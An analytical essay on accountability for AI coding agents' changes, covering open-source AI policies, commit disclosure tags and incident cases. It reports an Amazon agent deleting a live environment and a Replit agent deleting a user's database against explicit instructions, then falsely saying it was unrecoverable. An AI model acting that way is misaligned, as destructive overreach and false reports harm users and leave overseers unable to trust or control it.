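Projects that accept code from strangers often decide in advance who is responsible for it. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents from 31 companies, projects and individuals, published between October 2025 and October 2026, about how to adapt or replace pull requests. They identify five functions of a pull request, and the relevant one here is recording who proposed and who approved a change. Accountability appears as a problem in 21 of the documents, including seven of the nine by maintainers, meaning that it was unclear who was responsible for a change and under which policy.

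The most common remedy was to limit who may contribute. Ten documents linked this limit to accountability, while five proposed giving agents their own identities and defined permissions. These counts can't show how common either remedy is across the industry, because 22 of the 50 documents came from companies selling related products.

Four projects show how such rules work. *AI Coding Assistants* covers the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has a project-wide policy. The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* covers the programming language's main repository. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* applies to outside contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program.

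| Project | Who answers for the change | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | The human submitter | Review all AI-generated code, check its licence and sign off personally |
| LLVM | The contributor, who always counts as its author | Read all generated code and text before asking for a review, and be able to answer questions |
| Rust | The contributor | Find a willing reviewer first, test the change well and fully understand it |
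| Ghostty | The outside contributor | Explain the change, and how it interacts with the rest of the system, without AI help |

None of the four lets an agent take a person's place. The kernel project forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, because only a human can legally certify this. It also requires a person to send the report when an assistant finds a bug. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, except for one approved bot that maintains build files. In the Rust project, contributors "cannot place any blame on an LLM".

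Of the four AI policies, only Rust's requires the reviewer, as well as the contributor, to commit to understanding the code. No one has to review a change written by a language model, and a reviewer must agree to do so before the contributor opens the pull request. This is fairer than giving reviewers unexpected work and blaming them for faults they miss. It also puts the contributor and reviewer in contact before the review begins, though both may be unaware of a third person's plans.

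Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that a polished pull request used to be a sign that somebody had put effort into it and understood it. With language models, reviewers can no longer safely assume this. The demand for understanding is an attempt to restore that assurance.

Ghostty's demand comes closest to addressing coordination, because it includes how a change interacts with the rest of the program. Karel could still meet it and break the renewal page. He could explain, without AI help, that the page calls Ruth's function and prints the date it returns, which was true until she changed the function. The policy also exempts Ghostty's maintainers, so it wouldn't apply to established colleagues like Ruth and Karel.

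### Disclosure that people leave out

Responsibility is easier to trace if contributors disclose that they used an agent. In September 2026, the Linux kernel's guidelines still asked them to add an "Assisted-by" tag to each commit made with an agent's help. In a message to the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for recording the model as well. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against a model, or if a model turned out to tend to introduce a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet wasn't sure that the record would prove useful for either purpose.

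Many contributors didn't add the tag disclosing AI use. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 had one, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it. The kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement in October, and by November the published guidelines no longer included it.

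Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026) quotes a report from the news site LWN of a suggestion to put this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that developers will no longer be able to tell easily whether a defect came from AI-generated code. The objection is sound but overstated, because the mailing list is public and archived. An investigator could look up the letter, though that takes longer than searching commits for a tag. The suggestion helps a reviewer deciding whether to accept a patch more than it helps somebody trying to explain a failure two years later.

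LLVM explicitly makes the same choice. It asks contributors to label substantial amounts of generated content so that reviewers know what they are looking at, not to track which code came from a model.

Rust's policy says that moderators can't enforce many of its rules. It is meant to remove plausible deniability, so that a contributor who doesn't disclose using a model is knowingly breaking the rule. Dishonesty can lead to a warning and then a ban. Ghostty blocks people who contribute bad AI-generated work and adds them to a public list that other projects can use. It also automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. These penalties may discourage careless work, but they also give people a reason to hide their use of AI.

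### An interruption at Amazon

A dispute at Amazon shows that who answers for an agent's change can depend on what people mean by responsibility. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to people familiar with the incident, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

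Amazon responded publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one region. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem with those permissions. It also rejected the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting AWS.

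The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The *Financial Times* described the action that caused the interruption, and Amazon described the control that should have prevented it. Both can be right, because an agent can choose a destructive action that the company failed to block.

"User error" is still a doubtful description of a problem with access controls. The engineer may have chosen to let the agent proceed, but may not have set the permissions or decided that a second approval was unnecessary. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a change to how the company works, so the company probably had much of the power to prevent the failure. Blaming the user then looks a lot like an example of Elish's crumple zone.

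Amazon's argument about other tools is somewhat persuasive, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer might have been less likely to do so. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, had a commercial reason to blame something else. Without the agent's logs and the exact instructions, outsiders can't tell how much the engineer knew before the deletion began.

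### Where the launcher rule works

Making the launcher responsible has clear advantages. Almost every change has a launcher, who chose to use the agent, knows what it was asked to do, and can usually stop it. The rule also discourages people from submitting work they haven't read. If Karel's agent writes a page that crashes on every loan, he has no good excuse, because he would have seen the fault if he had opened the page once.

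Defenders of a strict rule could add that it should apply even when the person who launched the agent didn't know about a dependency, because the rule gives launchers a reason to find out. This argument works for dependencies in the repository. An agent can list every caller of a function in seconds, so a launcher whose agent breaks one should usually have known about it.

Asking before each task works badly for knowledge that only a colleague has. Suppose Karel starts 40 agent tasks a month and has four colleagues. To be sure of hearing about every planned change, he would have to ask each colleague before each task, which is 160 questions a month. Ruth may change what her function returns twice a year, and would need to send the team only one message each time.

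The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the renewal page, that is Ruth. Anyone changing an interface would have a duty to warn others, even if an agent writes the code. If Karel's agent had changed the function, Karel would have had the duty to warn Ruth.

The duty to respond is easier to assign than blame. Even when Karel isn't to blame, it is reasonable for him to answer the librarians' first call, switch off the broken page and find out whom to involve. If the team treats responding as an admission of fault, he has a reason to argue about fault while readers are still looking at a blank page.

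### Reviewers, owners, employers and tool makers

Reviewers should answer for what they could reasonably have found in the material they had. Moving responsibility to them is attractive because a second person has looked at the code. But Ruth's reviewer would see a correct function with a correct test, and may already have more changes than they have time to read. Making reviewers responsible for everything they approve would encourage them to refuse agents' work or approve it without recording what they checked.

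An interface owner is better placed to prevent a mismatch because their job is to know what both sides assume. But they can answer for one only if they hear about changes before the merge and have the authority to delay them. Otherwise, they take the blame for mismatches they had little power to prevent. If the interface has no owner, the next person to consider is whoever divided the work.

The employer often answers for an agent's change, and also decides what access agents have, whether changes need a second approval, and how much work each person must deliver. If a target such as doubling the number of merged pull requests leaves developers no time to read the code, the person who set it shares responsibility for what they miss. An employer can also compensate customers, which an individual developer usually can't. Volunteers on an open-source project have no employer to compensate users,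 and most open-source licences disclaim any warranty, so users may get an explanation and a repair but rarely compensation.

The maker of an agent has the most control over the agent's faults. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin had launched the agent, but Replit controlled both the agent and the environment that allowed the deletion. The false report is also a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what went wrong.

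A tool maker has much less control over the renewal page. Replit or Anthropic could train an agent to ask more questions, but neither company could know what the librarians had told Ruth.

Responsibility therefore depends on which control failed:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who should lead the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a written rule or an existing caller | The launcher | The launcher |
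| Somebody changed an interface without warning the people who relied on it | Whoever made the change or launched the agent that made it | That person, together with the owner of the broken code |
| Two changes disagreed about an interface that had no owner | Whoever divided the work | A person whom the manager names |
| The agent had access that its task didn't require | Whoever set or approved the permissions | The team that runs the system |
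| The agent ignored an explicit instruction or got past a safeguard | The tool maker, and the employer if it could have limited the damage | The team that runs the system, with the tool maker's help |

A single failure can fit more than one row. At Amazon, the permissions were too broad, nobody had to give a second approval, and the agent may also have chosen badly. A team can't identify these causes from a rule that assigns every failure to whoever launched the agent.

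The team also needs people to describe honestly what they did. If Karel expects punishment whenever his name is on a broken change, he has a reason to leave out that an agent wrote the page or that he only skimmed it. The team needs those facts to prevent the next failure. It can ask him to repair the page and explain how he used the agent, and save punishment for recklessness or dishonesty.
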